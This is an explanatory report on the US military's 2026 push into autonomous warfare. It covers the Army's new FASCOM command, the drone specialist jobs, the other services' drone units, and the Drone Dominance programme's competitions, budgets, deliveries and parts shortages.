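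Congress may find the new system hard to follow. The Pentagon must send it regular cost reports on the largest weapons programmes and notify it when their costs rise sharply. West's portfolio excludes the programmes that were already in this category in June, and a drone effort made up of many small purchases might never qualify for it. Other Pentagon offices must consult the portfolio manager before they discuss drone programmes with Congress. West is to send monthly progress updates to the deputy defense secretary rather than to Congress.

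The memo also makes the manager responsible for deciding which information about the portfolio is secret. Some of it should be, since an enemy who knew which frequencies a drone used could jam it. But Congress would need failure rates, prices and delivery times to check West's results, and the Pentagon has kept Replicator's delivery count secret for more than a year after the programme's deadline. Even if the Senate bill's separate budget category for drones becomes law, members would still have to ask for test results and delivery times, either in the law that sets up the command's buying powers or in the annual spending bill.

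## What the Army and the other services are to set up

Hegseth discussed AUTOWARCOM with the civilian heads of the services on 14 October 2026, in a panel at the annual meeting of the Association of the United States Army (AUSA) in Washington. AUSA is a private association that supports the Army. At its three-day meeting, Army leaders explain their plans and companies show weapons they hope to sell. Defense News' *Pete Hegseth to discuss autonomous warfare at AUSA Annual 2026* (2026) gives the panel's title as "Project Agincourt: Autonomous Warfare" and lists Owen West as the moderator. The other speakers it lists are acting Army secretary Adam Telle, acting Navy secretary Hung Cao, Air Force secretary Troy Meink, and Derrick Anderson, the assistant secretary for special operations.

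Hegseth said each service would set up a component command, Myers and Tucker reported. That could mean three secretaries setting up five headquarters, since Cao oversees both the Navy and the Marine Corps, and Meink oversees both the Air Force and the Space Force. Hegseth's plan goes further than the Senate committee's bill for a drone command, which includes no requirement for the Space Force.

Telle had already signed an order for the Army's part. Press coverage up to early December shows no comparable order from Cao or Meink, so the only known commitment for their services is Hegseth's general one. Telle and Cao are acting secretaries, and a permanent successor to either could reconsider how many people and how much money the new headquarters should get.

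### What a component command does

A component command has two superiors. Army Cyber Command, for example, takes operational orders from Cyber Command, but the Army pays and promotes its soldiers and supplies their ordinary equipment. Its commander has to persuade the Army to send enough good people and then answer to Cyber Command for what they achieve.

Each service's drone component could own the drone units, as Army Special Operations Command owns the Green Berets and Rangers, or it could run the schools, write the tactics and test the equipment while the drone crews stay in ordinary brigades. Central ownership suits long-range attack drones better than the infantry's quadcopters. Hegseth has not said which arrangement he prefers, but the headquarters the Army has chosen is much better equipped to run schools and tests than to own drone units.

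### The Army's new command

Telle signed his memo, "Army Autonomous Initiatives", on 1 October, the day after Hegseth's speech at Quantico. Demarest, who saw the memo first, lists four main orders in it.

| Telle's order | What it means | First steps |
|---|---|---|
| Establish the Army Futures and Autonomous Systems Command (FASCOM) | A headquarters to develop autonomous units and tactics | The Army renamed an existing command on 13 October |
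| Build autonomous equipment into at least six kinds of formation | Official units designed around robots and drones | The Army chose the first kinds to develop |
| Designate an acquisition executive for autonomy | One senior buyer for the Army's priority systems | Telle gave the task to the Army's chief weapons buyer |
| Add 15X and 390A posts to "all applicable Army units" | Drone and robot specialists throughout the Army | The first 390A class graduated in October |

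The memo told the Army's vice chief of staff to establish FASCOM but did not name its leader, according to Scanlon (2026), in *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*. Twelve days later, General Christopher LaNeve, the acting Army chief of staff, announced at AUSA that Futures and Concepts Command would become FASCOM. A three-star general will lead it, according to Lawrence (2026), in *Three-star will head Army’s new autonomy command*, but the Army did not say who. Lieutenant General Michael McCurry, who led the old command, already holds that rank.

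So far the Army has mostly given an existing command, Futures and Concepts Command, a new name and a new priority, though some headlines describe it as creating a command. Futures and Concepts Command worked out how the Army should be organised, equipped and trained to fight years from now. The Army formally activated it only in October 2025 and held the ceremony at Fort Eustis, Virginia, in February 2026, according to Army Times' *Army marks elevation of Futures and Concepts to full command* (2026).

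Lawrence reports that FASCOM inherits three subordinate commands. Combat Capabilities Development Command runs the Army's research laboratories, and Joint Modernization Command tests new equipment in large exercises. Medical Research and Development Command works on subjects such as vaccines and battlefield injuries, most of which have little to do with robots. LaNeve said FASCOM's work "goes beyond drones", though he probably wasn't referring to medical research.

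*Army converts Futures and Concepts Command to Futures and Autonomy Command* (Myers, 2026) describes FASCOM as the Army's component organisation under AUTOWARCOM. This is an unusual choice because component commands normally supply forces, while FASCOM has inherited scientists, doctors and people who run experiments. It could design a good drone company, but it would need units from elsewhere in the Army to send one to the Persian Gulf.

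FASCOM's commander could also end up with two four-star superiors. The old command belonged to the Army's Transformation and Training Command. If FASCOM stays there, its commander will answer to the general who leads that command on Army matters and to AUTOWARCOM's commander on drones.

### What happened to Army Futures Command

The Army has tried before to speed up modernisation with a new headquarters, creating Army Futures Command in Austin, Texas, in 2018 to decide what the future Army needed and get it to soldiers. The command and the Army's acquisition office then disagreed about who was in charge of new weapons. Christine Wormuth, the Army secretary under President Biden, signed a directive that narrowed the command's role and confirmed that the acquisition office led the main weapons programmes, according to Defense Daily's *New Army Memo Narrows Futures Command’s Role, Reasserts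 ASA (ALT)’s Responsibilities*.

Defense One (2025) reported that by the spring of 2025, people in the Army had been discussing for a couple of years whether to fold the command into another, after it became clear that the command had not sped up modernisation as intended. Hegseth ordered the merger that April in a memo published by the Department of Defense (2025). Hooker, an outside expert, told Defense One that "overhauling the entire acquisition process is the more fundamental need".

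Hooker's point applies to FASCOM too. The command can propose a robot minesweeper and test a prototype, but it needs someone else, with money and contracting officers, to buy a hundred of them. Telle's memo gives that job to the new acquisition executive, who works outside FASCOM. This avoids the confusion of 2018, when two organisations each thought they were in charge, but it leaves FASCOM dependent on another office's priorities. It will work only if the executive has money to buy what FASCOM's trials show to be useful.

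### The autonomous formations

LaNeve told FASCOM to start with equipment for corps. A corps is a headquarters that commands several divisions, often more than 40,000 soldiers in all, and has its own artillery and engineers. It plans attacks much deeper into enemy territory than a brigade does, so it needs larger machines with longer range than the infantry's quadcopters. According to Lawrence, the first subjects are:

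- long-range fires, meaning artillery, rockets and missiles;
- watercraft;
- armoured reconnaissance;
- breaching, which means clearing a path through mines and other obstacles;
- helicopters that work with drones;
- aerial surveillance.

Demarest reports that Telle's six or more formations include aviation, armour, sustainment (the Army's word for supply and repair) and training. The two lists overlap but don't match exactly. Neither gives the sizes of the units, so an "autonomous" artillery unit could be anything from a platoon with two robot launchers to a full battalion.

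The first units are for experiments. Federal News Network's *Army creates new formations to test autonomous warfare* (2026) is tagged with the Army's I, III, V and XVIII Corps, so the trials may involve all four. These corps have very different problems. For example, I Corps would fight across the Pacific, while V Corps is responsible for Army forces in Europe, so a supply boat without a crew is far more useful to I Corps.

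Breaching is probably the task on the list best suited to robots. When an army attacks through a minefield, its engineers traditionally drive up to the edge, fire a rocket that pulls a long explosive charge across the mines, and then push a plough through the gap. The enemy knows where they must go and aims at them. A robot could carry the charge and the plough over a short, predictable route, with the engineers controlling it from cover. But a robot that breaks down in the gap blocks it, and soldiers may have to tow it out under fire. According to a news list beside the U.S. Army's *Hands-On Experiment*, the Army chose four contractors for its Engineer Autonomous Breaching Capability in July 2026.

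A helicopter crew normally has to rise above the trees or a hill to see a target, and the target's defenders can then see the helicopter. The Army wants crews in the helicopter units to use a drone's cameras for "over-the-horizon" targeting instead. According to Lawrence, this pairing began at Fort Rucker in Alabama, the home of Army aviation.

According to Federal News Network, Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, told the AUSA audience that if a Coco robot can get from one place to another, "surely your Army can figure this out". Coco robots are small machines that deliver takeaway food along pavements. The comparison leaves out most of the difficulty, because delivery robots have good maps, a phone signal and a remote operator who can help, and they don't face an enemy trying to destroy them.

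Telle's order to create "force structure" could have the most lasting effect. Each official Army unit has a document that lists every post and every major piece of equipment it should have. The Army tries to fill those posts each year and has to budget for the equipment. By contrast, a commander who lends 20 soldiers to a robot experiment can take them back when another job comes up.

Congress limits the Army's total size, so every soldier in a new robot company has to come from somewhere else. Cuts to existing units are one source. In an April 2025 memo, Hegseth ordered the Army to cut its crewed attack helicopter units, add "inexpensive drone swarms", and give up some armoured and aviation units, according to the Department of Defense. He also told the Army to have uncrewed systems in every division by the end of 2026.

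The Army has another use for the savings from those cuts. In April 2026 Major General Clair Gill, who then commanded Fort Rucker, explained that Army aviation was giving up its older AH-64D Apache helicopters and its air cavalry squadrons. It was using the money saved to speed up the MV-75, a new crewed tiltrotor, according to the U.S. Army's *Maj. Gen. Gill outlines Army Aviation transformation at AUSA Luncheon*. The Army can't spend the same money again on drones, though it can retrain some of the pilots and mechanics.

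### A buyer for autonomy

The Army reorganised its weapons buying before Telle's memo. To make one person accountable for each broad area, it put six portfolio acquisition executives in charge of fires, ground manoeuvre, air manoeuvre, command and control, supply and ammunition, and protection. According to the U.S. Army's *Army revolutionizes acquisition process to deliver warfighting capabilities faster*, each executive is responsible for equipment from the first requirement to repairs and foreign sales.

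An executive for autonomy fits awkwardly into this scheme because autonomy cuts across all six areas. A robotic rocket launcher, for example, would concern both the fires executive and the autonomy executive. If the first wants a longer range and the second wants a common control system, somebody has to decide which gets the money. Telle's priorities for fiscal 2027 include autonomous fires, combat vehicles, resupply by water, breaching, and surveillance and targeting, according to Demarest. Most of these already have an executive in charge.

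There is still a good reason for the new post. Brigadier General Anthony Gibbs, who leads an Army office called Mission Autonomy, found that two separate offices managed ground systems, two managed aircraft and several managed command and control. These offices had set requirements for particular machines, but nobody had written what Gibbs calls "the integration rules", according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Army Is Building Its Autonomy Enterprise From the Integration Up*. As a result, soldiers controlled each machine separately.

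A platoon with three drones and two ground robots from five offices may have five controllers, five kinds of battery and five soldiers looking at screens. It has more equipment but fewer people free to fight. With common controls, one or two soldiers might run all five machines, and a drone that spotted a mine could send the mine's position directly to a ground robot.

Gibbs's office exists to make that possible. Its teams are to "work with every portfolio in our Army", Gill said at the activation ceremony, according to the U.S. Army. The office would be an obvious base for the new executive. Its briefing has a sensible rule for buying: use what industry already sells, modify it if necessary, and develop something new only as a last resort.

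The Army executive's decisions will not be final. Under the June memo from the Department of War, an Army robot boat may also need approval from West's portfolio office, and AUTOWARCOM may have its own view once it opens.

### The 15X and 390A specialties

The Army gives every job a code. A 15X is an enlisted specialist in small and medium drones. Demarest notes that the Army called this its newest role in August 2026. It combines two older jobs, flying drones and repairing them. A 390A, or robotics technician integrator, is a warrant officer. Warrant officers rank between enlisted soldiers and commissioned officers, and most spend their careers as technical experts instead of moving between command and staff posts.

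If a battalion's drones kept crashing, the 15X might find a faulty motor and replace it. The 390A would deal with problems between systems, such as a software update that stopped the drones from sending pictures to the artillery. Having both makes sense because drones change quickly, and a unit that has to wait for a contractor may be stuck with a fault for weeks.

Telle ordered more "authorizations" for both jobs, meaning approved posts, not the people to fill them. If, to use invented figures, the Army added a 390A post to each of 150 battalions and the school produced 30 graduates a year, filling the posts would take five years even if nobody left or was promoted. The first class of 390As graduated at the start of October, and some of its members are going to the experimental units that FASCOM supports, according to Lawrence. Other units will presumably have to wait for later classes.

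The order covers "all applicable" units, so the Army must decide which units qualify. A tank battalion and a drone company plainly need specialists. It is less clear whether a military police company or a field hospital does, although both may soon have to use drones or defend themselves against them.

Fort Rucker is to be the Army's centre for drone autonomy, Lawrence reports. The base had already started the Unmanned Advanced Lethality Course for attack drone pilots in August 2025. *U.S. Army Aviation Center of Excellence Launches Unmanned Advanced Lethality Course* (Herlick, 2025) describes students learning on simulators of small drones that a pilot flies through the drone's own camera. Around the same time, more than 400 people watched the base host the Army's largest flying demonstration of industry drones and its first live-fire range for armed drones, according to *Army leaders, stakeholders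 discuss future of UAS transformation* (Collins and Hamilton, 2025).

Fort Rucker is a reasonable choice, but Army aviators are used to protecting expensive aircraft and their crews through long training, strict maintenance and careful control of airspace. A drone that an infantry squad expects to lose within days needs much less of this. Hegseth reclassified the smallest drones as consumable supplies in 2025 for that reason. The 15X remains an aviation job, so infantry units will depend on the aviation branch to train people for work that is more like firing a mortar than flying a crewed aircraft.

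Even with specialists, the Army still needs to teach ordinary soldiers to fly drones. If a platoon's only drone pilot is wounded, the platoon can't use its drones. An infantry soldier with a few weeks' training can probably fly a simple quadcopter well enough, and the Army could keep its 15Xs for harder work such as flying through jamming or keeping several drones in the air.

### Units and trials already under way

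Gibbs's office had three "mission teams", each linked to a division, well before Telle's memo. The U.S. Army's *CPE Mission Autonomy Overview* (2026), a February briefing, divides the work as follows.

| Division | Kind of force | Tasks for robots and drones |
|---|---|---|
| 1st Cavalry Division, Texas | Tanks and armoured vehicles | Reconnaissance, screening, breaching, placing obstacles |
| 4th Infantry Division, Colorado | Infantry in wheeled armoured vehicles, with some tanks | Finding targets, calling for artillery, attack drones, extending radio range, electronic warfare |
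| 25th Infantry Division, Hawaii | Light infantry for the Pacific | Resupply, moving the wounded, surveillance, guarding bases |

Each team defines what its kind of formation needs, looks for products that might work, and tests them with soldiers. The tests start with units already reorganising at home, then move to the Army's combat training centres, where a brigade fights a realistic practice battle against a resident opposing force. These battles are a better test than a vendor's demonstration because the opposing troops are trying to win and will attack any weak radio link they find.

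Each division has a task that suits it. The 25th would have to fight on islands, where moving ammunition and casualties could be harder than finding the enemy, so the briefing envisages heavy-lift drones and uncrewed boats that travel between islands. For the 4th, drones and ground robots would spot a target and send its exact position directly to the artillery's fire-control software, saving the minutes that soldiers now spend reading out coordinates and typing them in.

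The briefing also lists electrical power, radio spectrum, bandwidth, cyber attacks and electronic warfare as problems the teams have to solve. Any of them can stop a robot unit. A company with 50 drones needs somewhere to recharge hundreds of batteries, and a generator is noisy and hot enough for an enemy to find. If every drone sends video at once, the radio network may fail even without jamming.

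The 82nd Airborne Division, the Army's parachute force, has some of the hardest requirements because it must be ready to send troops abroad within hours. Its robots must fit into transport aircraft, and its paratroopers may have to carry the batteries themselves. Demarest reported in March 2026 on the division's "machine-fueled fight" in Louisiana, where the Army has a combat training centre. At Fort Bragg, the division's home in North Carolina, he photographed quadcopters made by Perennial Autonomy packed into a trailer that the caption calls a "Bee Hive". Such a trailer could let a few soldiers move and launch many drones, but it would also be an attractive target.

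Army special operations forces are training their own robot technicians. Major General Jason Slider, who leads their main school, said the technicians learn to adapt robots to the mission, the enemy and the terrain, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The job sounds very close to that of a 390A. Special operations units are good places to start because they are small, experienced and used to modifying equipment. The Army will find it harder to get the same results from a 20-year-old new to a tank battalion.

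The Army has also tested larger ground robots. At Fort Irwin, California, in March 2024, it sent armed, uncrewed electric vehicles with eight wheels to support infantry on foot in a mock town, as the photograph with Lawrence's article shows. The photograph with Scanlon's article shows soldiers in Poland checking the balance of a Hornet, a one-way attack drone they had assembled themselves. This takes skill, since a badly balanced aircraft may crash on launch, and it gives some idea of the work the 15Xs will do.

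The public accounts of these trials cover equipment more than results. Three numbers would show whether the new formations work: how many soldiers it takes to run each machine, how many machines are still working after a week, and how often a unit with robots beats a similar one without them. The combat training centres could measure all three. If a robot company needs as many soldiers for repairs, transport and control as it replaces at the front, it may still be worth having because fewer people are in danger, but it won't make the Army smaller or cheaper.

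### What the Army showed at AUSA

Drones and robots dominated the exhibition, according to Defense News' *Recap* (2026), and Aviation Week's *Debrief* (2026) also noted how many companies had brought them. The Army's own announcements were more mixed. Newsroom America's *Army Redesignates Futures Command as Autonomy Command at AUSA 2026* (2026) lists several:

- The K9, a South Korean howitzer with a crew, received the US designation XM-1776.
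- HADES, a crewed spy plane based on a business jet, was on cost and on schedule.
- Companies outside the two existing teams, Lockheed Martin and Boeing with Anduril, would get a chance to compete in a "shoot-off" to supply a new interceptor for the Indirect Fire Protection Capability, which defends bases against drones and cruise missiles.
- Project Gatekeeper, a place to test the security of new software, would open on 23 October and cut approval times from months to minutes.

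*LaNeve to industry* (Sampson, 2026) reports that LaNeve told industry, "We are not walking away from modernization." The first two items on the list support the view that the Army is adding drones to its traditional weapons, as Hegseth suggested at Quantico, and does not plan to replace howitzers with them.

Gatekeeper may be important to drone units because the fix for a change in enemy jamming is often new software, and a fix that waits months for a security check is useless. If the project does cut that wait to minutes for drones, it would remove a delay that neither FASCOM nor AUTOWARCOM could avoid by giving orders. The fast checks would have to be reliable, because an enemy who got malicious code into a common control system could affect every drone that used it.

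Several officers at the show worried about the lack of a full-year budget. General Clark, who commands the Army's forces in the Pacific, called stopgap funding under a continuing resolution (CR) the "biggest challenge" for his command. "We have more experience operating under CR than we do with an appropriation," he said, according to *Media Monitor*. Andrew Evans, an Army intelligence official, said the HADES programme was going well but warned that stopgap funding could complicate production.

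Under stopgap funding, the Army could still carry out parts of Telle's memo. It can rename a headquarters, retrain soldiers and move posts between units without new money, because it already pays those people. It can also run trials with research funds it already has. But it generally cannot start new programmes, so the robot boats and breaching vehicles on Telle's list for this fiscal year may have to wait. The Army could end up with trained specialists and official units before it has much equipment for them.

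### The other services

The Air Force has the most experience with drone careers. Its crews have flown armed Predators and Reapers since the early 2000s, and it has had a separate career field for drone pilots for well over a decade. Enlisted sensor operators work the cameras and guide the weapons. An experimental unit at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada is working out how to use the service's new jet drones, the Collaborative Combat Aircraft. Their planned missions include airstrikes, reconnaissance and serving as decoys, according to Military Times.

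The Navy created an enlisted job called robotics warfare specialist in 2024 for sailors who operate and maintain uncrewed vessels and other robots. It has also formed squadrons for uncrewed vessels in San Diego. One began with a few ship-sized vessels such as the Sea Hunter, which is about 40 metres long and has crossed much of the Pacific. A later squadron uses large numbers of small, fast boats.

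The Marine Corps treats small attack drones mainly as an infantry weapon. In January 2025 it set up an Attack Drone Team at Quantico to compete against other units, develop tactics and teach them to the rest of the Corps. Marines with ordinary infantry jobs take courses in flying small drones, while the Corps's Reaper squadrons have full-time specialist crews. Colonel Andrew Konicki, who heads the Corps's work on ground-based air defence, told reporters that "swarms" kept him up at night, according to Military Times.

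| Service | Examples of drone units | Who operates the drones |
|---|---|---|
| Army | Experimental formations under FASCOM | 15X and 390A specialists, and ordinary soldiers with extra training |
| Navy | Uncrewed boat squadrons in San Diego | Robotics warfare specialists, with sailors from other fields |
| Marine Corps | Attack Drone Team; Reaper squadrons | Infantry with extra training; full-time Reaper crews |
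| Air Force | Reaper squadrons; experimental unit for jet drones | Full-time drone pilots and sensor operators |

The Space Force isn't in the table because it has no obvious force of drones to contribute, unless the Pentagon counts satellites.

These differences make a single model for component commands unlikely to work. An Air Force component that included the Reaper squadrons would be large from the start, but a Reaper costs tens of millions of dollars, which is hard to reconcile with AUTOWARCOM's mission of "cost-effective" drones. Without the Reapers and the jet drones, the Air Force would have far less to offer. The Marines' attack drones are cheap enough for AUTOWARCOM, but they are operated by infantry squads that the Corps won't want to give up.

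### Who will control the specialists

Under Telle's memo, the 15Xs and 390As will be soldiers with a new code, in Army posts, and the Army will decide their promotions and most of their assignments. AUTOWARCOM will not control their careers unless Congress changes the law.

Special Operations Command does not control promotions either. By law, its commander monitors the promotions of special operations forces and coordinates with the services on their assignments, training, retention and special pay. The Army itself removed much of the career problem in 1987 by making Special Forces a separate branch with its own career path. Until then, officers who spent a long time in Special Forces risked falling behind colleagues who had stayed in the infantry or artillery.

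The Air Force's experience with drone pilots shows that a service can run into staffing and career problems and then fix them. In 2014 the GAO reported that the Air Force had missed its recruiting goal for drone pilots the previous year by almost 40 per cent. Its existing drone pilots were overworked and less likely to be promoted than most other officers. Over several years the Air Force responded with larger bonuses, more crews and more attention to the pilots' careers. In 2019 the GAO found that their promotion rates had become similar to other pilots'. No combatant command had taken over the pilots' careers, but Congress and the GAO had kept asking about them.

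Congress could set a promotion expectation for drone specialists like the one it set for officers in joint posts. In the 1980s ambitious officers avoided joint headquarters because their own services did not reward the work. The 1986 law that shaped today's combatant commands set an expectation that officers in joint posts would be promoted at rates comparable to their peers', and made the Pentagon report the figures. A similar rule for drone specialists would show within a few years whether the services valued them, and it would be much easier to pass than a law moving promotion boards to AUTOWARCOM.

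Assignments could cause more friction than promotions. Suppose the 25th Infantry Division has one experienced 390A, and AUTOWARCOM wants her for six months to train crews in the Persian Gulf. The command can argue that she will help hundreds of soldiers there. The division's commander can reply that his robots will stop working without her, and that he may have to fight in the Pacific. Formally, the Army decides, but AUTOWARCOM's commander could appeal to the defense secretary. The Army has trained only one class of 390As so far, so there will be many such arguments, and the division will lose some unless the Army trains enough people for both.

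## The plan for millions of one-way attack drones

Hegseth expects the drones to arrive much faster than the specialists who will fly and repair them. At the AUSA panel on 14 October 2026, he predicted "hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems this year" and numbers "into the millions in years to come" (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*). He wants about $50 billion to reach those numbers, but Congress had not approved the money by early December. According to the last public figures, from August, American companies were delivering a few thousand small attack drones a month.

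### What the target counts

Hegseth did not say what size of drone he meant, and the cost could differ more than tenfold depending on the size. The Pentagon hopes to pay about $3,000 for each small, camera-steered first-person-view (FPV) drone, so a million would cost about $3 billion. The Low-cost Unmanned Combat Attack System (LUCAS), the American counterpart to the Shahed, reportedly costs around $35,000 each, or about $35 billion for a million.

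For now, "hundreds of thousands" can only refer to the smaller drones. Drone Dominance buys first-person-view (FPV) drones, and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) was to lead on larger one-way attack drones, according to a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing transcript (2026). Drone Dominance has ordered tens of thousands of drones. The Pentagon's largest published delivery of one-way attack drones for deep strikes is just over 1,300.

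"This year" is also unclear. Calendar 2026 had eleven weeks left when Hegseth spoke, and the programme had ordered about 30,000 drones and planned to buy another 60,000. In December 2025, the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* reported that he had promised only "tens of thousands" for 2026 and "hundreds of thousands" by 2027. Fiscal 2027, which began two weeks before the panel and ends the day before AUTOWARCOM is due to open, fits his words better. To reach even 200,000 in that fiscal year, companies would have to deliver almost 17,000 a month.

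Hegseth may have been counting orders, though, because his phrase "dealing with" could mean ordering, building or issuing the drones. Travis Metz, who runs Drone Dominance, told Reuters in July that the programme would have ordered just under 200,000 drones in total by February 2027 (Stone, 2026). Many of those would still be in factories that spring.

The official targets have also changed. In December 2025 the Pentagon planned to buy about 340,000 small drones over two years. In written testimony a few months later, West (2026) put the goal at more than 200,000 by January 2028. That figure is a minimum, so the Pentagon could still reach the original target. Hegseth gave no date for the millions of drones.

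### The money

The Pentagon uses the name "Drone Dominance" for two efforts with very different budgets. The Drone Dominance Program, which buys FPV drones, has $1.1 billion over two years. The fiscal 2027 budget request includes $53.6 billion for a much broader "Drone Dominance initiative". Other reports describe roughly the same request as money for DAWG.

Congress has already funded the smaller programme. In a video quoted by Fox News' *War Secretary Pete Hegseth highlights America's 'Drone Dominance' push*, Hegseth called it "a billion-dollar program funded by President Trump's Big Beautiful Bill", the reconciliation law of 2025. The current purchases can continue even if Congress rejects his new request.

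Less than a third of the $53.6 billion would buy uncrewed systems, according to Oliverio's breakdown:

| Purpose | Request, fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed systems | $16.9 billion |
| Defence against them | $14.4 billion |
| Contested logistics (supplying forces under attack) | $13.5 billion |
| Collaborative autonomy | $4.5 billion |
| Institutional systems and personnel | $4.3 billion |

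The first row covers more than one-way attack drones, so the breakdown does not give a budget for Hegseth's target. The total is four times the $13.4 billion that the Pentagon sought for autonomous systems a year earlier, according to DefenseScoop (2026). The Pentagon also asked for $21 billion for munitions, counter-drone technology and aircraft such as the Air Force's new jet drones.

The $50 billion that Hegseth mentioned in October is probably the same money as the $53.6 billion, so adding them to get more than $100 billion probably counts one request twice. Oliverio and IANS's *US plans millions of drones for future wars* (2026), both published in October, describe the sums as separate, but neither identifies a second request. In April, Breaking Defense (2026) reported that most of the nearly $55 billion planned for DAWG depended on reconciliation, and SOFX put the share that needed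 a reconciliation bill at $53.6 billion.

Reconciliation lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. The House and Senate first adopt a budget resolution that sets how far certain committees may change spending or taxes. Those committees write the changes, and the Senate votes on the combined bill after limited debate. Under the Senate's Byrd rule, any senator can challenge a provision that has no more than an incidental effect on the budget, and keeping it in the bill takes 60 votes. A reconciliation bill could therefore pay for a million drones, but a provision giving AUTOWARCOM control over promotions would be vulnerable to a challenge.

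The money in such a bill is "mandatory", which means the law itself provides it, often for several years, without an annual appropriation. That suits a manufacturer deciding whether to build a new production line. MeriTalk reports that $39.2 billion of the request is for multi-year investments. But Hegseth described the $50 billion as a one-time sum, and a manufacturer that builds a line to make a million drones a year would need more orders after the first few million.

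The request is part of the $350 billion that the Pentagon hoped to get through reconciliation in fiscal 2027, on top of $1.15 trillion in regular appropriations. Congress has passed neither, and the final amount for attack drones depends on negotiations between the House and the Senate.

If reconciliation fails, the small drones are the easiest part of the plan to save. At $3,000 each, a million would cost about 0.3 per cent of the Senate's $1.1 trillion defence bill. Larger drones and boats would be harder to fit into the bill. Stopgap funding is a more immediate problem for all of these, because it generally bars the Pentagon from raising production rates.

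### How Drone Dominance buys

Drone Dominance grew out of an executive order that Trump signed in June 2025. The programme holds four competitions, called Gauntlets, about six months apart. Companies bring their drones, military operators fly them through simulated missions, and the Pentagon places orders with the highest scorers. Under the original plan, the number of winners would fall from 12 to five, the total order would rise from 30,000 drones to 150,000, and the price per drone would fall from $5,000 to $2,300. By June 2026 the final target price had risen to about $3,000, according to the War Department's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway*.

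| Competition | Date and place | Winners | Drones to be ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauntlet 1 | February–March 2026, Fort Benning, Georgia | 11 companies | About 30,000 |
| Gauntlet 2 | August–September 2026, Fort Carson, Colorado | 9 companies | About 60,000 |
| Gauntlet 2.5, for "bomber" drones | Planned for October 2026 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Gauntlet 3 | Around February or March 2027 | Not yet chosen | Roughly 110,000, judging by Metz's total |
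| Gauntlet 4 | Around autumn 2027 | 5 companies in the original plan | 150,000 in the original plan |

The operators at Gauntlet 1 had only two hours of training on each system, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners*. Such short training favours drones that an ordinary soldier can learn quickly. The winner was the Shrike 10 Fiber, made by the British-Ukrainian partnership Skycutter. It trails up to 12.4 miles (20 kilometres) of fibre-optic cable.

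The drones improved quickly between the competitions. Only 24 per cent of those at Gauntlet 1 reached 10 kilometres. At Gauntlet 2, all 11 models in the long-distance test reached 15 kilometres (Harper 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*). Operators flew 1,858 sorties with 23 models from 19 companies. Perennial Autonomy won the "deep strike" category, and Neros, a California company founded by drone racers, won the category for close-quarters fighting.

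Deliveries were slower than planned. The companies that won Gauntlet 1 were supposed to deliver half their drones within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half. On 25 August, more than five months after the competition, the programme's website listed 22,320 drones ordered and 13,440 delivered (Roblin, 2026, *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*). Officials usually give the first order as 30,000. The difference between the two order figures may be drones they held back to reward early delivery, since Neros got a bonus order for 2,000.

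Delivered drones are not necessarily ready for use. The site listed every drone from Skycutter and two other companies as awaiting inspection. Roblin could not tell whether inspectors had found faulty parts or were behind schedule.

Only Neros, Griffon Aerospace and Ukrainian Defense Drones had completed their orders by that date. A few weeks later, Griffon and Ukrainian Defense Drones were not among the winners of Gauntlet 2. Perennial had taken over another company's order from Gauntlet 1, and the website showed no deliveries from it, though it had supplied many other drones directly to military units. Holding a competition every six months gives the Pentagon better drones, and three companies that lost at Gauntlet 1 were among the winners of Gauntlet 2. But a company that hires workers and orders motors for one round may have no customer in the next. Including punctual delivery in the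 scores would reduce that risk.

The Pentagon has already paid less per drone than Drone Dominance's final target price. The Marine Corps bought about 8,000 FPVs from Neros for $17 million, or roughly $2,125 each, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1*. The prices may not be directly comparable, because a price can include or leave out warheads, spare batteries and the pilot's controls.

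### Deliveries to the Middle East

On 4 November the Pentagon announced that it had delivered more than 25,000 systems to Central Command in 2026 for about $782 million. The announcement, reprinted in Seapower's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026), divides them as follows:

- more than 24,000 counter-drone systems;
- just over 1,300 one-way attack drones;
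- more than 100 uncrewed boats and underwater vessels.

Attack drones thus made up about 5 per cent of the deliveries. The Pentagon credits them all to the portfolio manager's office, which did not exist until the end of June, so Task Force 401 and DAWG must have started much of the work.

Dividing $782 million by 25,400 gives an average of about $31,000 per item, for a mixture that could include handheld jammers, radars, interceptors and boats. It is not the price of a drone, though it happens to be close to the reported price of a LUCAS. The Pentagon has not published a price for any of the items in the mixture.

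The total is a poor guide to the price of each attack drone, because a small change in one assumption changes the estimate greatly. If the boats cost $1 million each and the counter-drone systems averaged $20,000, together they would cost $580 million, leaving $202 million, or about $155,000 per attack drone. If the counter-drone systems averaged $28,000 instead, only $10 million would remain, or less than $8,000 per attack drone.

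### What limits production

FPVs are fairly simple to assemble, but the parts are harder to get because China makes most of the cheap ones. Roblin blames the late deliveries on a shortage of permitted motors, batteries, sensors, computer chips, navigation systems and speed controllers, which are small circuits that regulate a motor's power.

The rules on Chinese parts have also become stricter. A 2019 law stopped the Pentagon from buying drones with Chinese flight controllers, radios or cameras, but it did not list motors or batteries. Metz conceded in July that the "vast majority" of drones in the first phase probably had Chinese motors, according to *Пентагон визнав* (2026), a Ukrainian account of his Reuters interview. The Pentagon barred Chinese motors and batteries for Gauntlet 2. The companies that fell behind on the first 30,000 drones were mostly still using Chinese motors, and the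 next order is twice as large.

Each of a quadcopter's four motors typically contains 14 small magnets made with neodymium, a rare-earth metal, so a million quadcopters would need about 56 million magnets. China makes around nine-tenths of the world's rare-earth magnets and has restricted exports of some of the materials used in them. New magnet plants are opening in the United States, but carmakers and missile manufacturers also want their output.

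The Pentagon has to check where all these parts come from. The Defense Contract Management Agency inspects drones for the "Blue List" of approved products. After a military unit sponsors a drone and sends it in, inspectors log every component, according to the Air Force Test Center's *DCMA champions ‘Drone Dominance’ objectives*. Approving components individually should save time, because a motor that passes once can go into many drones.

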